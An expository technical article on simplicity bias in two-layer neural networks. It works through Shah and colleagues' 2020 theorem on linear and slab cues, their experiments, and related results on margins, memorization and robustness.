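# How two-layer networks learn when a linear cue and a nonlinear cue both predict the label

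## The setting and what was believed before 2020

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks trained with gradient methods to rely on the simplest cue that predicts the label. It is clearest in two-layer networks, which have a single hidden layer and are small enough for researchers to analyze mathematically how their weights change during training. To study which cue a trained network uses, researchers give it inputs that contain two. One coordinate is a linear cue, which predicts the label with a single threshold. Other coordinates form a nonlinear cue, which predicts the label equally well but only with a nonlinear boundary.

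### Two cues for one label

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, posed the question using a small synthetic dataset. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the first coordinate x₁ equals y. The second coordinate x₂ is 0 when y = −1, and +1 or −1 with equal probability when y = +1. The remaining d − 2 coordinates are Gaussian noise. The label can be predicted from the sign of x₁ or from whether |x₂| exceeds 1/2. The rule for x₂ has to be nonlinear because the positive examples lie on both sides of the negative ones, so no single threshold on x₂ separates the classes. Both rules classify every example correctly, so accuracy on ordinary test data cannot show which one a trained network computes.

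A k-slab is a coordinate on which the two classes occupy k alternating intervals. A correct rule for it needs k − 1 linear pieces, so the 3-slab above needs two and a 5-slab needs four, while a linear cue needs one. Shah and colleagues measure simplicity by this count, which is exact for synthetic coordinates and much looser elsewhere. In their example of telling white swans from bears, colour is a nearly linear cue that fails on polar bears, and shape is a complex cue that hardly ever fails. However, nobody can count the linear pieces of "shape".

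The other nonlinear cue in this literature is the XOR rule, in which the product of two ±1 coordinates determines the label. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, set y = −x₁x₂, so the label is +1 when the two coordinates differ. Neither coordinate alone predicts the label. The rule can be written as ½(|x₁ − x₂| − |x₁ + x₂|), which a network needs four hidden units to compute. Their linear cue, the shortcut, is a third coordinate that agrees with the label with probability 1 − λ, for some λ below 1/2, whereas x₁ in the slab dataset always predicts the label correctly. Examples on which the shortcut agrees with the label form the majority group, and the rest form the minority group.

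In the 3-slab, positive and negative values of x₂ are equally frequent within the positive class, so the average of x₂y is zero. The same holds for each XOR coordinate. The best linear predictor therefore gives these coordinates no weight.

### The network, the loss and the two regimes

The network computes f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ φ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ). Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a bias bⱼ and applies a fixed function φ. The output is the sum of the hidden units' values, weighted by aⱼ. The sign of f(x) is the predicted label, and the decision boundary is the set of inputs where f(x) = 0. The usual choices for φ are the ReLU, max(0, z), and the leaky ReLU, max(αz, z) with α between 0 and 1, which outputs αz instead of 0 when z is negative.

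To simplify, proofs often fix the aⱼ or leave out the biases. On the slab dataset, a bias-free network that uses x₂ alone outputs exactly 0 on every negative example, so it can use the slab coordinate only in combination with others. With biases, |x₂| − 1/2 is a correct rule and takes three hidden units.

Training lowers the average loss over the examples. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y f(x)), is zero once the output has the right sign and a size of at least 1, and the example then stops affecting the weights. The logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y f(x))), never reaches zero, so the outputs keep growing as long as training continues. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves the weights a small step against the gradient of the loss on a random batch of examples. In the online version, every batch contains new examples. Gradient flow is gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps, dθ/dt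 = −∇L(θ), where θ collects all the parameters. Theorists like it because they don't have to account for the step size.

How far the hidden weights move during training depends largely on their initial scale. In the lazy regime they barely move, and the first-order expansion f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀) around the initial parameters θ₀ stays accurate. The network then behaves like a linear model on the fixed features ∇f(x; θ₀), which is a kernel method whose kernel is called the neural tangent kernel. Large initial weights produce this regime, as does very large width under a suitable scaling. In the rich regime, the hidden weights turn toward directions in the data. This regime usually starts from small weights or from the mean-field scaling, in which the output is an average over hidden units. Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *The Surprising Simplicity of the Early-Time Learning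 Dynamics of Neural Networks*, point out that networks of practical width usually move far from their initial kernel.

### Two margins

Several later theorems concern "the margin" of a network, and the word has two meanings that point in different directions on this very data.

The input margin of a data point is its distance to the decision boundary in input space, or the size of the smallest change to the input that flips the prediction. Without the noise coordinates, the slab dataset has only three distinct points, (−1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). Each is at distance 1 from the boundary x₁ = 0 and at distance 1/2 from the slab rule's boundary, |x₂| = 1/2. The bent boundary 2x₁ + |x₂| = 1/2, which uses both coordinates, is at distance √5/2, about 1.12, from each point. No boundary can be farther from all three points, because this distance is half the gap between the classes.

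*Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) defines the normalized margin of a network with parameters θ as the smallest value of y f(x) over the dataset, divided by ‖θ‖ᴸ, where L is the power with which the output grows when all parameters grow together. For the two-layer network L is 2, since doubling every parameter quadruples the output. A large normalized margin means that the network produces correct outputs of decent size from small weights. The paper's own convergence theorem covers symmetric data.

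For a linear model w·x, the normalized margin and the input margin coincide, because the distance from x to the boundary is y w·x/‖w‖. With hidden units, they can differ. On the three points above, the bias-free ReLU network f(x) = φ(x₁) − φ(−x₁) = x₁ has y f(x) = 1 everywhere and ‖θ‖² = 4, which gives a normalized margin of 1/4. No other bias-free ReLU network has a larger one. The unit φ(x₂) is active on only one of the two positive points, so covering both through the slab coordinate takes two units, whereas φ(x₁) covers both alone. The extra weight lowers the normalized margin. Maximizing the normalized margin therefore yields a rule that ignores x₂, while maximizing the input margin yields a rule that uses it. Even if gradient training provably reaches the maximum normalized margin, the boundary may run closer to the data than necessary.

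### Testing which coordinate a network uses

Shah and colleagues test what a network relies on by randomizing part of its input. In each example, they replace the values of a chosen set of coordinates, S, with those from another random example, and leave the label and the other coordinates, Sᶜ, unchanged. The new values in S are still typical but carry no information about the label. The researchers then record the network's accuracy, its AUC (how well its outputs rank positive examples above negative ones) and the distribution of its outputs.

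If randomizing S reduces accuracy and AUC to 0.5 and shuffles the outputs across the two classes, the predictions depend on S, and no other part of the input can substitute for it. If randomizing S leaves all three measurements essentially unchanged, the network ignores S. Shah and colleagues conclude that a network relies only on S when randomizing S produces the first result and randomizing the rest of the input, Sᶜ, produces the second.

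Accuracy alone would not show whether a network uses x₂. The function with the largest input margin, f(x) = 2x₁ + |x₂| − 1/2, uses both coordinates, but its sign always matches that of x₁. Its accuracy therefore falls to 0.5 when x₁ is randomized and stays at 1 when x₂ is randomized, and both values are as they would be if f did not depend on x₂. The other measurements do detect the effect of x₂. When x₁ is randomized, a random positive example still outranks a random negative one with probability 3/4, compared with 1/2 by chance. When x₂ is randomized, some outputs shrink in size from 2.5 to 1.5. However, the swaps create inputs that never occur in the data, such as x₁ = −1 with x₂ = 1, so the test partly measures how the network extrapolates.

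### What earlier work had shown

The theory of gradient training on separable data began with linear models. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) studied a linear predictor w·x trained on linearly separable data with losses such as the logistic. Many weight vectors fit such data perfectly, and since no finite w minimizes the loss, the length of w grows without bound. They proved that the direction of w still converges to that of the maximum-margin separator ŵ. From any starting point, with a small enough step size, w(t) equals ŵ log t plus a remainder that grows at most like log log t. This happens because the loss has an exponential tail, so once the outputs are large, the examples nearest the boundary supply almost all of the gradient and w becomes a combination of those examples.

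The loss falls like 1/t, but on almost every dataset the distance to the maximum-margin direction shrinks only like 1/log t. Soudry and colleagues gave this slow convergence as a reason why training past zero error can still improve a classifier. They also warned that other optimizers, including Adam, have a different bias. The theorem does little to settle which cue a network learns, because it covers linear models, which cannot express the slab rule.

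Brutzkus, Globerson and colleagues (2017), in *SGD Learns Over-parameterized Networks that Provably Generalize on Linearly Separable Data*, moved to a two-layer leaky ReLU network. They fixed the output weights, trained the hidden weights by SGD on the hinge loss, one example at a time, and again assumed linearly separable data. Overfitting was a concern because a wide enough network has weights that fit the training set perfectly but fail on new data. They adapted the classical convergence proof for the Perceptron, an early linear classifier, to bound the number of weight updates before SGD reaches zero training loss. The bound depends on the separation of the data, the leak α and the step size, but not on the network's width. Because SGD makes few updates, a small number of training examples determine the final network, and this bounds the test error regardless of width. The guarantee fails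 with plain ReLU units because the loss has bad local minima. The result also does not determine which function the network learns. On separable data with an additional slab cue, it is equally consistent with a network that uses x₁ alone and one that uses both coordinates.

Experiments on image data suggested that, early in training, a linear classifier can account for most of what a network's predictions reveal about the label. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, measured how much of this information a linear classifier's predictions explain. They trained networks to separate the first five classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, from the last five. When the network matched the best linear performance, the linear classifier explained 0.80 of the information, compared with 0.31 for a random classifier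 equally informative about the label. The network then continued to improve, but the amount explained by the linear classifier stayed the same, even when training continued until the network fitted every example. This finding concerns agreement between predictions, and Nakkiran and colleagues stress that the network's decision boundary may be very complex even in this early phase.

Earlier work left the cause of the linear phase open, and Hu and colleagues supplied a proof for two-layer networks. Under squared loss, with the width and the number of examples somewhat larger than the input dimension d, gradient descent on the hidden weights gives nearly the same predictions as gradient descent on a linear model of the inputs. This holds for a number of steps proportional to d log d divided by the step size, which is long enough for the linear model to come close to its optimum when the data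 are well conditioned. The proof shows that the neural tangent kernel at initialization is close to the kernel of a linear model, but it does not require the network to stay in the lazy regime later. In their simulation with d = 50, the network and the linear model had indistinguishable losses for the first 1,000 steps. By then the linear model had converged, while the network continued to improve.

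The theorem assumes that the input coordinates are independent after a linear transformation. The slab dataset violates this, since x₂ is 0 exactly when x₁ is −1, but the result still suggests that the network would first learn a linear model, which would put no weight on x₂. What happens next is less clear. In both groups' experiments, the linear classifier made mistakes that more complex functions could correct. When x₁ already classifies every example correctly, no mistakes remain to push the network toward x₂.

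Nakkiran and colleagues proposed that large networks generalize because they prefer simple functions early in training and retain them. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) cite later evidence that networks learn in a fixed order, with differences between class means first, then covariances, then higher-order statistics. Shah and colleagues remark that earlier work presented simplicity bias purely as a virtue, in settings where every predictive feature was simple. They also noted that maximum-margin classifiers should withstand small changes to the input, yet real networks were known to fail under tiny ones.

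Still, the linear theory and the capacity of large networks together made it natural to expect that a large network would use every predictive coordinate to keep its boundary far from the data. Adding 49 slab coordinates like x₂ to x₁ increases half the gap between the classes to ½√53, about 3.6, while the boundary x₁ = 0 keeps its input margin of 1. A ReLU network with 101 hidden units can represent the boundary that attains the larger margin, so a network with thousands of units would be expected to find something close to it.

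## The 2020 proof for one linear and one three-slab coordinate

Shah and colleagues proved that a two-layer network can fall short of this expectation even with a single slab coordinate. Their theorem concerns the small dataset described earlier, which they call LSN (linear, slab and noise). It has x₁ = y, a 3-slab coordinate x₂ and Gaussian noise. After a few steps of gradient descent, the network classifies new examples almost perfectly and relies almost entirely on x₁.

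### The slab rule without biases

The network in the theorem is f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ φ(wⱼ·x), with k ReLU units and no biases. Without biases, it cannot compare |x₂| with a fixed threshold such as 1/2, but it can use |x₁| in place of the constant because |x₁| is 1 on every example. The slab rule |x₂| − ½|x₁| equals ½ on every positive example and −½ on every negative one, regardless of the sign of x₁. This rule takes only four hidden units, φ(x₂), φ(−x₂), φ(x₁) and φ(−x₁). So if a network with hundreds of units leaves the slab coordinate unused, the cause is something other than a lack of capacity.

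The slab rule does require larger weights. Shah and colleagues fix the output weights aⱼ at +1/√k or −1/√k at random, and the proof assumes for simplicity that exactly half are positive. The network can implement the linear rule by giving each hidden unit a weight of size 2/√k on x₁, with the same sign as its output weight. On a positive example, k/2 units are active and each contributes 1/√k × 2/√k, so the output is 1. On a negative example, the output is −1. To produce the same outputs from 2|x₂| − |x₁|, with weights of equal size within each group, the units with positive output weights need weights of size 8/√k on x₂ and the others need weights of size 4/√k on x₁. The squares of the hidden weights add up to 4 for the linear rule and 40 for the slab rule.

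### The theorem

Shah and colleagues train only the hidden weights, using the hinge loss. The initial weights are independent Gaussians with variance 1/(dk log⁴ d), where d is the input dimension and k is the number of hidden units. The number of examples lies between cd² and dᵅ/c, where c is a constant and α is a fixed number above 2. The dimension d must exceed a constant multiple of √k log k, so the network may have many more hidden units than inputs. The step size η is at least of order 1/√log d. Training takes a bounded number of steps, each on a fresh batch.

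At the end, with probability at least 1 − 1/poly(d), the test error is at most 1/poly(d), where poly(d) stands for some power of d. The theorem also gives the sizes of the weights in every hidden unit:

| Weight of a hidden unit | Typical size at the start | Size at the end |
|---|---|---|
| On x₁ (linear) | 1/(√(dk) log² d) | (2/√k)(1 − c/√log d), plus a smaller error |
| On x₂ (slab) | 1/(√(dk) log² d) | at most of order 1/(√(dk) log d) |
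| On all noise coordinates together (length of the vector) | 1/(√k log² d) | at most of order 1/(√k log d) |

The linear weights end up just below 2/√k, the value at which x₁ alone produces outputs of ±1 and the hinge loss is zero. The linear cue is therefore enough to remove almost all of the loss. The slab weight is smaller than the linear weight by a factor of order √d, up to logarithms. Its bound is the same as that for an average noise coordinate, so the theorem does not show that the network treats a perfectly predictive slab coordinate differently from noise.

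Brutzkus and colleagues had already proved that leaky ReLU networks reach low test error on linearly separable data. Theorem 1 also describes the function the network computes. It applies to the rich regime, since the hidden weight vectors grow by a factor of about 2 log² d during training, or about 42 at d = 100.

Shah and colleagues describe this outcome as simplicity bias "at the cost of margin", because they expect a large-margin network to give the two coordinates equal weight. On LSN, ignoring the second coordinate reduces the achievable input margin only if the network has biases. With biases, the best boundary has an input margin of about 1.12, compared with 1 for the boundary x₁ = 0. Without biases, any network that ignores the noise outputs 0 wherever x₁ = x₂ = 0, and every negative example is at distance 1 from such a point. Its input margin therefore cannot exceed 1, which the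 linear rule already attains. The network in the theorem has no biases, so although it provably neglects a predictive coordinate, it loses no input margin by doing so.

### Why the linear weight grows first

At the start, every output is close to 0, so the hinge loss is active on every example. The first step of gradient descent adds ηa times the average of y·x to the weights w of a hidden unit with output weight a, counting examples on which the unit is inactive as zero.

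For the linear coordinate, y·x₁ is always 1, so the average is the share of examples on which the unit is active, which is about 1/2 for random weights. For the slab coordinate, y·x₂ is 0 on negative examples and is +1 and −1 equally often on positive ones. If the unit is equally likely to be active on both sides of the slab, the two contributions cancel. The slab weight changes only because the unit's random initial weight w₂ makes the unit slightly more likely to be active on one side.

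The size of this push follows from the noise. Let s be the length of the unit's weight vector on the noise coordinates. The noise then adds s·Z to the unit's input, where Z is a standard normal variable. On positive examples with x₂ = 1 the unit is active with probability Φ((w₁ + w₂)/s), where Φ is the normal distribution function, and on those with x₂ = −1 with probability Φ((w₁ − w₂)/s). Each group is a quarter of the data. Leaving out the common factor ηa, the two pushes are:

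- linear: ½Φ(−w₁/s) + ¼Φ((w₁ + w₂)/s) + ¼Φ((w₁ − w₂)/s), which is about 0.5 at the start
- slab: ¼[Φ((w₁ + w₂)/s) − Φ((w₁ − w₂)/s)], which is about 0.2·w₂/s at the start

With d = 100, s is about ten times the standard deviation of a single weight, so a unit whose w₂ is one standard deviation above zero has w₂/s ≈ 0.1. It is active on 54% of the positive examples on one side of the slab and 46% of those on the other. The push on w₂ is a quarter of the difference, or 0.02, and the push on the linear weight is 25 times as strong. This ratio grows like √d because each added noise coordinate makes w₂ a smaller part of the unit's input.

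In the theorem's setting, the slab weight cannot catch up after the linear weight's stronger first push, because the first step changes which examples activate each unit. With d = 100, k = 100, η = ½ and exact averages over the data, a typical unit with a positive output weight starts with w₂ ≈ 0.0005 and s ≈ 0.005. After one step, w₁ is about 0.025 and w₂ about 0.0015. The linear part of the unit's input is now five times as large as the typical noise, so the unit is active on almost every positive example and almost no negative ones. It is equally active on both sides of the slab, so the contributions to w₂ cancel. Units with negative output weights are active only on negative examples, where x₂ is 0, so their slab weights receive no push either.

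The push on the linear weights stays at one half because each unit is active on one whole class. In the example, w₁ grows by 0.025 per step and reaches 2/√k = 0.2 after eight steps, while w₂ stays near 0.0015. The hidden units are now scaled copies of φ(x₁) and φ(−x₁), and their weighted sum is close to x₁.

### The proof by induction

Shah and colleagues turn this argument into a proof by induction over the training steps. They use a fresh batch at each step, so the examples are independent of the current weights and batch averages stay close to their expected values. The lower limit on the number of examples keeps the sampling error in each coordinate to order 1/d, up to logarithms, which is smaller than the slab push of order 1/√d. The upper limit ensures that, with high probability, no example in the batch has enough noise to distort the estimates.

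Shah and colleagues show by induction that four properties hold at every step. Every example has y f(x) < 1. After t steps, each unit's linear weight is tηa/2, up to a small error. The slab weight and the noise vector each stay within a bound that grows by a factor of 1 + η/4 per step. The run has at most 4/η steps, so these bounds grow by less than a factor of e in total.

The property y f(x) < 1 keeps the hinge loss active, as the gradient formulas require. It follows from the other three properties. If the slab and noise weights are small, a unit's input is about tηay/2, so the active units are those whose output weight has the same sign as y. There are k/2 of them, and each contributes tη/(2k), so y f(x) ≈ tη/4. This stays below 1 until t reaches 4/η, and the proof stops slightly earlier to allow for the errors.

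The same estimate bounds the test error, because the network misclassifies a new example only if the example's noise is unusually large. Shah and colleagues published the work at NeurIPS, where a reviewer asked for more detail on this last step but did not expect the theorem to be wrong.

The proof of the bound on the slab weight has a gap at the first step. It limits the slab push using the inequality p(w₁/s)/s ≤ 1, where p is the normal density. This holds once w₁ is much larger than s, but at the start w₁/s is close to 0 and 1/s is about √k log² d, so the left side is far above 1. In the example with d = 100 and k = 100, it is about 85. The first step can therefore leave slab weights of order η/√(dk), which exceeds the theorem's bound by a factor of order η log d. Shah and colleagues also remark that the slab weights hardly change from their initial values, but the typical slab weight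 in the example triples. These corrections affect only logarithmic factors, so the linear weight still exceeds the slab weight by a factor of about √d.

The constants are a more serious restriction. The proof assumes d ≥ exp((8cₙ/η)²), where cₙ is at least 14, and η must be below 4 for the run to contain at least one step. Together these conditions require d to be at least e⁸⁰⁰. The numbers for d = 100 illustrate the mechanism, but the theorem as proved does not cover them.

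The main lemma also assumes that d/log d exceeds a constant multiple of the width k. This would keep the width below the dimension d, although Shah and colleagues say that the result holds for widths of order d²/log d. The argument appears not to need the stricter condition, which is meant to control a sampling error, because that error shrinks with the width at the same rate as the bound on the noise weights.

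### A smaller linear gap

Just before the theorem, Shah and colleagues say their claim holds even when the linear margin is "significantly smaller" than the slab margin. Margin here means the gap between the classes along one coordinate. The theorem does not establish this claim, because the linear cue in LSN has the larger gap. The linear gap is 2, from −1 to 1, and the slab gap is 1, from 0 to ±1.

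In the gradient calculation, let x₁ = γy, so that the linear gap is 2γ and LSN has γ = 1. Reducing γ below 1 lowers the push on w₁ from 1/2 to γ/2. A given w₁ also shifts the unit's input by only γw₁, so a unit takes about 1/γ² times as long to become active on one class alone. Until then, the slab weight of a unit with a positive output weight keeps growing at a rate proportional to its current size.

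The table follows the typical unit from the earlier example through three steps, first with γ = 1 and then with γ = 0.1. At γ = 0.1, the linear gap is a fifth of the slab gap.

| Step | w₁ with γ = 1 | w₂ with γ = 1 | w₁ with γ = 0.1 | w₂ with γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.0015 | 0.0025 | 0.0015 |
| 2 | 0.050 | 0.0015 | 0.0050 | 0.0046 |
| 3 | 0.075 | 0.0015 | 0.0074 | 0.0138 |

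With the smaller gap, the slab weight is nearly twice the linear weight after three steps. By then the unit is active mainly on one side of the slab, so the contributions to w₂ no longer cancel.

For infinitely small steps, the growth rate of the slab weight w₂ is proportional to p(γw₁/s) as long as w₂ is small compared with s. Adding this up as w₁ increases gives a total growth factor of e^(1/(2γ²)), which is about 1.6 for γ = 1, 7.4 for γ = 0.5, and more than 10²¹ for γ = 0.1. The slab weight starts at about s/√d, so it has to grow by a factor of about √d before the unit becomes selective for one side. The two factors are equal when γ = 1/√log d. Well above this value the network relies on the linear cue, while below it the slab weight has time to grow enough for the unit to become selective.

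At d = 100, the threshold is γ ≈ 0.47, which gives a linear gap of 0.93, almost the same as the slab gap. The threshold falls as d grows, so the claim is plausible for any fixed γ in high enough dimension, but the decline is very slow. For γ = 0.1, d would have to exceed e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) later proved a theorem for infinitely wide networks, but it does not cover these values of γ because it assumes γ ≥ 1 in the rich regime and γ ≥ 7 in the lazy one.

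### Longer training, a trained output layer and other data

The theorem describes the network at a moment when the hinge loss is still slightly positive on every example. A few more steps would bring the outputs to 1, where the gradient is zero and training stops. The slab weight would probably still be tiny then, though Shah and colleagues do not prove this.

With the logistic loss, training never stops in this way, and Theorem 1 does not establish which rule the network eventually learns. Lyu and colleagues' convergence theorem does not apply to LSN either, because it requires symmetric data, and LSN contains positive examples with x₁ = x₂ = 1 but no negative ones with x₁ = x₂ = −1. There is still some reason to expect a linear rule, because the rule x₁ has the largest normalized margin of any bias-free ReLU network on the noise-free data.

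Work on other datasets suggests that late training can strengthen or weaken the bias. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024) found in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* that the bias grows stronger in the later stages of training on data with an XOR-like pattern. LaBonte and Muthukumar report preliminary evidence that a network can eventually learn an XOR rule alongside a linear shortcut if the shortcut is wrong on a constant fraction of examples. The linear cue in LSN is never wrong, so learning the slab coordinate as well would not correct any errors.

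Fixing the output weights probably matters less. If gradient descent also trained them, each output weight would initially change at a rate of about half the unit's linear weight, which is close to zero at the start. The first step would therefore be almost the same, and each unit would still become active on one class. Later the output weights would grow along with the linear weights, and the outputs would reach the hinge threshold sooner. LaBonte and Muthukumar train both layers with the logistic loss, and their network also learns the linear cue first.

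The result depends much more on the dataset. Morwani and colleagues call the data behind such results "very specialized", and a NeurIPS reviewer objected that Shah and colleagues stated claims about constructed datasets as if they applied to neural networks in general. The calculation depends on two features of LSN. The first is the large number of noise coordinates, which keeps each unit's chance tilt small. With a single noise coordinate, a unit with w₂ = s would start with a slab push of 0.17, about a third of the linear push, instead of 0.02.

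The second is the exact balance between the two sides of the slab. Suppose 60% of the positive examples have x₂ = 1 and 40% have x₂ = −1. The slab coordinate is then positively correlated with the label. Once a unit with a positive output weight is active on the whole positive class, its slab weight receives a push of ½(0.6 − 0.4) = 0.1 at every step, compared with 0.5 for its linear weight. The slab weight ends at about a fifth of the linear weight in any dimension, so the factor of √d disappears. Even then, all units with a positive output weight have the same tilt, and the network uses x₂ as a second, weaker linear cue without learning the slab rule.

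## The 2020 experiments with many slab coordinates and a noisy linear one

Theorem 1 covers a single slab coordinate and a short training run. Shah and colleagues also trained networks of ordinary size on data with up to 249 slab coordinates beside one linear coordinate. The networks' accuracy on new examples came from the linear coordinate alone, even when it was the less accurate cue.

### The data

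The main dataset, LMS-5 (linear and multiple 5-slabs), has 50 coordinates and 50,000 examples. On the first coordinate, positive examples are spread uniformly between 0.1 and 1, and negative ones between −1 and −0.1. Each of the other 49 coordinates is a 5-slab, with five intervals of width 0.24 and gaps of 0.2 between them. The coordinates are independent given the label. The gap between the classes is 0.2 on every coordinate, whereas in the theorem's dataset the linear cue has the wider gap.

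Shah and colleagues choose the interval probabilities so that both classes have the same variance on a slab coordinate. Both classes are also symmetric about zero, so they have the same mean and first differ in the fourth moment. But in the theorem's 3-slab, the variances differ.

A random rotation then mixes the coordinates, so no single input coordinate carries either cue alone. For a fully connected network with Gaussian initial weights, plain SGD behaves the same with or without the rotation. The rotation matters for convolutional networks and for optimizers such as Adam, which adjust the step size of each weight separately.

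### Results on LMS-5 and MS-(5,7)

A two-layer network with 100 hidden units learns LMS-5 perfectly. When Shah and colleagues randomize all 49 slab coordinates, its AUC stays at 1.00 and the distribution of its outputs hardly changes. When they randomize the linear coordinate, the AUC drops to 0.50. A network with 2,000 hidden units gives the same two values on data with 249 slab coordinates. Small contributions from so many independent coordinates would add up, so an AUC of 0.50 suggests that the networks barely use the slabs, if at all.

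Without the linear coordinate, networks trained on the same number of examples learn the slabs and reach 100% accuracy. So neither the network's capacity nor the amount of data explains why they fail to learn the slabs when the linear coordinate is present.

The preference also appears when both cues are nonlinear. In the dataset MS-(5,7), one 5-slab replaces the linear coordinate and the other 49 coordinates are 7-slabs. Two-layer networks rely only on the 5-slab, which needs two fewer linear pieces than a 7-slab.

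The NeurIPS area chair for Shah and colleagues' paper asked whether the effect requires many complex coordinates, since the experiments used about 50 and the theorem is uninformative for two. An appendix reports the same outcome with one linear coordinate and one 7-slab. The AUC was 0.51 after randomizing the linear coordinate and 1.00 after randomizing the slab.

The gradient calculation used for the theorem suggests why. Take a hidden unit without a bias whose initial weights point only along the 7-slab coordinate. On the first step, the average update to its linear weight is 0.275, leaving out common factors, and the average update to its slab weight is 0.016. The linear update is 17 times as large because the contributions of alternating intervals largely cancel in the slab update. For a 5-slab the ratio is about 6. The theorem relies on noise coordinates to weaken the slab update, but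 for a slab with more intervals the update is weak even without them.

### When the linear cue is less accurate

In the noisy version of LMS-7, 10% of the examples have a first coordinate drawn uniformly from −0.1 to 0.1, regardless of their label. The best threshold on this coordinate classifies 95% of examples correctly, while each of the 49 7-slab coordinates predicts the label perfectly. The training set has 40,000 examples, enough for the same networks to reach about 100% test accuracy from the slabs alone.

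Shah and colleagues searched 180 combinations of learning rate, batch size, momentum (which carries part of each step into the next) and weight decay (which shrinks the weights). They allowed up to 10 million updates per run and kept the network with the best accuracy on a separate validation set. The two-layer networks gave these results:

| Hidden units | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Test accuracy, slabs randomized | Test accuracy, linear cue randomized |
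|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98.4% | 94.0% | 94.1% | 49.8% |
| 200 | 99.8% | 94.9% | 94.6% | 49.8% |
| 300 | 99.5% | 94.8% | 94.6% | 49.7% |

A second hidden layer did not help. Simplicity bias therefore costs about five percentage points of accuracy on data from the training distribution itself.

The training accuracies show that the networks learned more than a threshold on the first coordinate. That coordinate is ambiguous in about 4,000 training examples, and a threshold misclassifies about 2,000 of them. The network with 200 hidden units makes only about 80 training errors but does no better than chance on new ambiguous examples, so it has memorized the labels of individual training examples.

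To fit the labels of the 4,000 ambiguous training examples, the network must have used the slab coordinates. Sorted by the first coordinate, those labels switch about 2,000 times, but a function of that coordinate alone, built from 200 ReLU units, has at most 200 bends. Shah and colleagues describe the networks as invariant to the slabs, but this can hold only for their accuracy on new data. Randomizing the slabs in test examples does not reveal the memorization, because the memorized details don't help on new examples.

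Memorization may also help keep the network from learning the slab rule. In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) trained a model on data with an easy cue that was right for 90% of examples and a weaker cue that was always right. Without noise coordinates, the model first learned the easy cue, then shifted to the accurate one to correct its remaining errors. When the data included noise coordinates, the model memorized the exceptions instead, which left no errors to push it toward the accurate cue.

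This cannot be the full explanation for the slab data. With weight decay above 0.0005, the networks of Shah and colleagues did not memorize the exceptions, and training and test accuracy stayed at 95% even after 10 million updates. The networks still had errors to correct, yet they did not learn the slabs. However, weight decay also penalizes the large weights that a slab rule needs, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of memorization. Enlarging the training set would be a cleaner test, because it makes memorization harder without penalizing the slab rule. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026) found on other data that networks move from simple shortcuts to complex features as the training set grows.

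### The cost in robustness

On LMS-5, ignoring the slabs makes the network less robust to perturbations. Shah and colleagues compare the learned rule with one that averages d classifiers, one for each coordinate. Suppose each classifier outputs +1 or −1. A perturbation must flip at least half of these outputs to change the result, and each flip requires a shift of at least 0.1 in a different coordinate. The perturbation's length must therefore be at least 0.1 × √(d/2), which is 0.5 for 50 coordinates and 1.1 for 250. The learned rule fails as soon as the linear coordinate changes sign, which takes a shift of between 0.1 and 1 regardless of the number of slabs.

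The researchers also computed universal perturbations, single vectors that change the predictions for many inputs. On LMS-5, 99.6% of the perturbation fell on the linear coordinate. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks were all vulnerable to nearly the same vector. Shah and colleagues suggest that perturbations designed for one model often work on another because different models rely on the same simple cue.

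The area chair for Shah and colleagues' paper considered this argument speculative, because the experiments don't show that simplicity bias causes the fragility of networks trained on natural data. Later proofs support that caution by showing that two-layer networks can be fragile for other reasons.

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, studied nearly orthogonal inputs of length √d. A network with one hidden unit per example can classify these inputs and tolerate perturbations of order √d, but gradient flow that drives the logistic loss to zero approaches a much more fragile network. When the number of examples is proportional to d and their inner products are bounded, adding a single vector of length of order 1 to one class and subtracting it from the other flips the network's prediction on every training example. The proof uses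 the fact that gradient flow converges in direction to a stationary point of the normalized-margin maximization problem, and shows that on these data every such point has a small input margin.

*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that is fragile even though it uses all the features. The data form k clusters with orthogonal centers, and gradient descent makes each hidden unit learn an average of several centers. Perturbations of order √(d/k) then make the network misclassify inputs, although there is a network that is robust to perturbations of order √d. Training on the cluster labels instead of the two classes makes the network learn the centers separately and become robust.

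### Attempts to remove the bias

Shah and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers, using every combination of four activation functions (ReLU, leaky ReLU, leaky ReLU with a trainable leak, and tanh) and three optimizers (SGD, Adam and RMSProp). Randomizing the simplest cue reduced the AUC to about 0.50 in all twelve combinations, on both LMS-7 and MS-(5,7). Dropout, which switches off random units during training, made no difference to two-layer networks on LMS-7.

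In later work on other data, changing the optimizer or activation function had more effect. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) reports that networks trained with Adam rely less on a simple cue than those trained with SGD. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), an activation function fitted to the harder cue made networks rely more on that cue, although the simple cue regained most of its influence with enough training.

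Changing the scale of the random initial weights from a tenth to ten times the usual size had no effect on the LMS-7 results. A reviewer of Shah and colleagues' paper proposed a harder test, starting from a network that already uses the slabs. The researchers trained a network on 7-slabs alone, mixed its weights with random ones, replaced an unused slab with a linear coordinate and resumed training. The network then relied only on the linear coordinate if the trained weights made up less than half of the mixture, but still partly relied on the slabs if their share was larger. Even the unmixed network also began to use the linear coordinate, possibly because its training loss was not yet zero.

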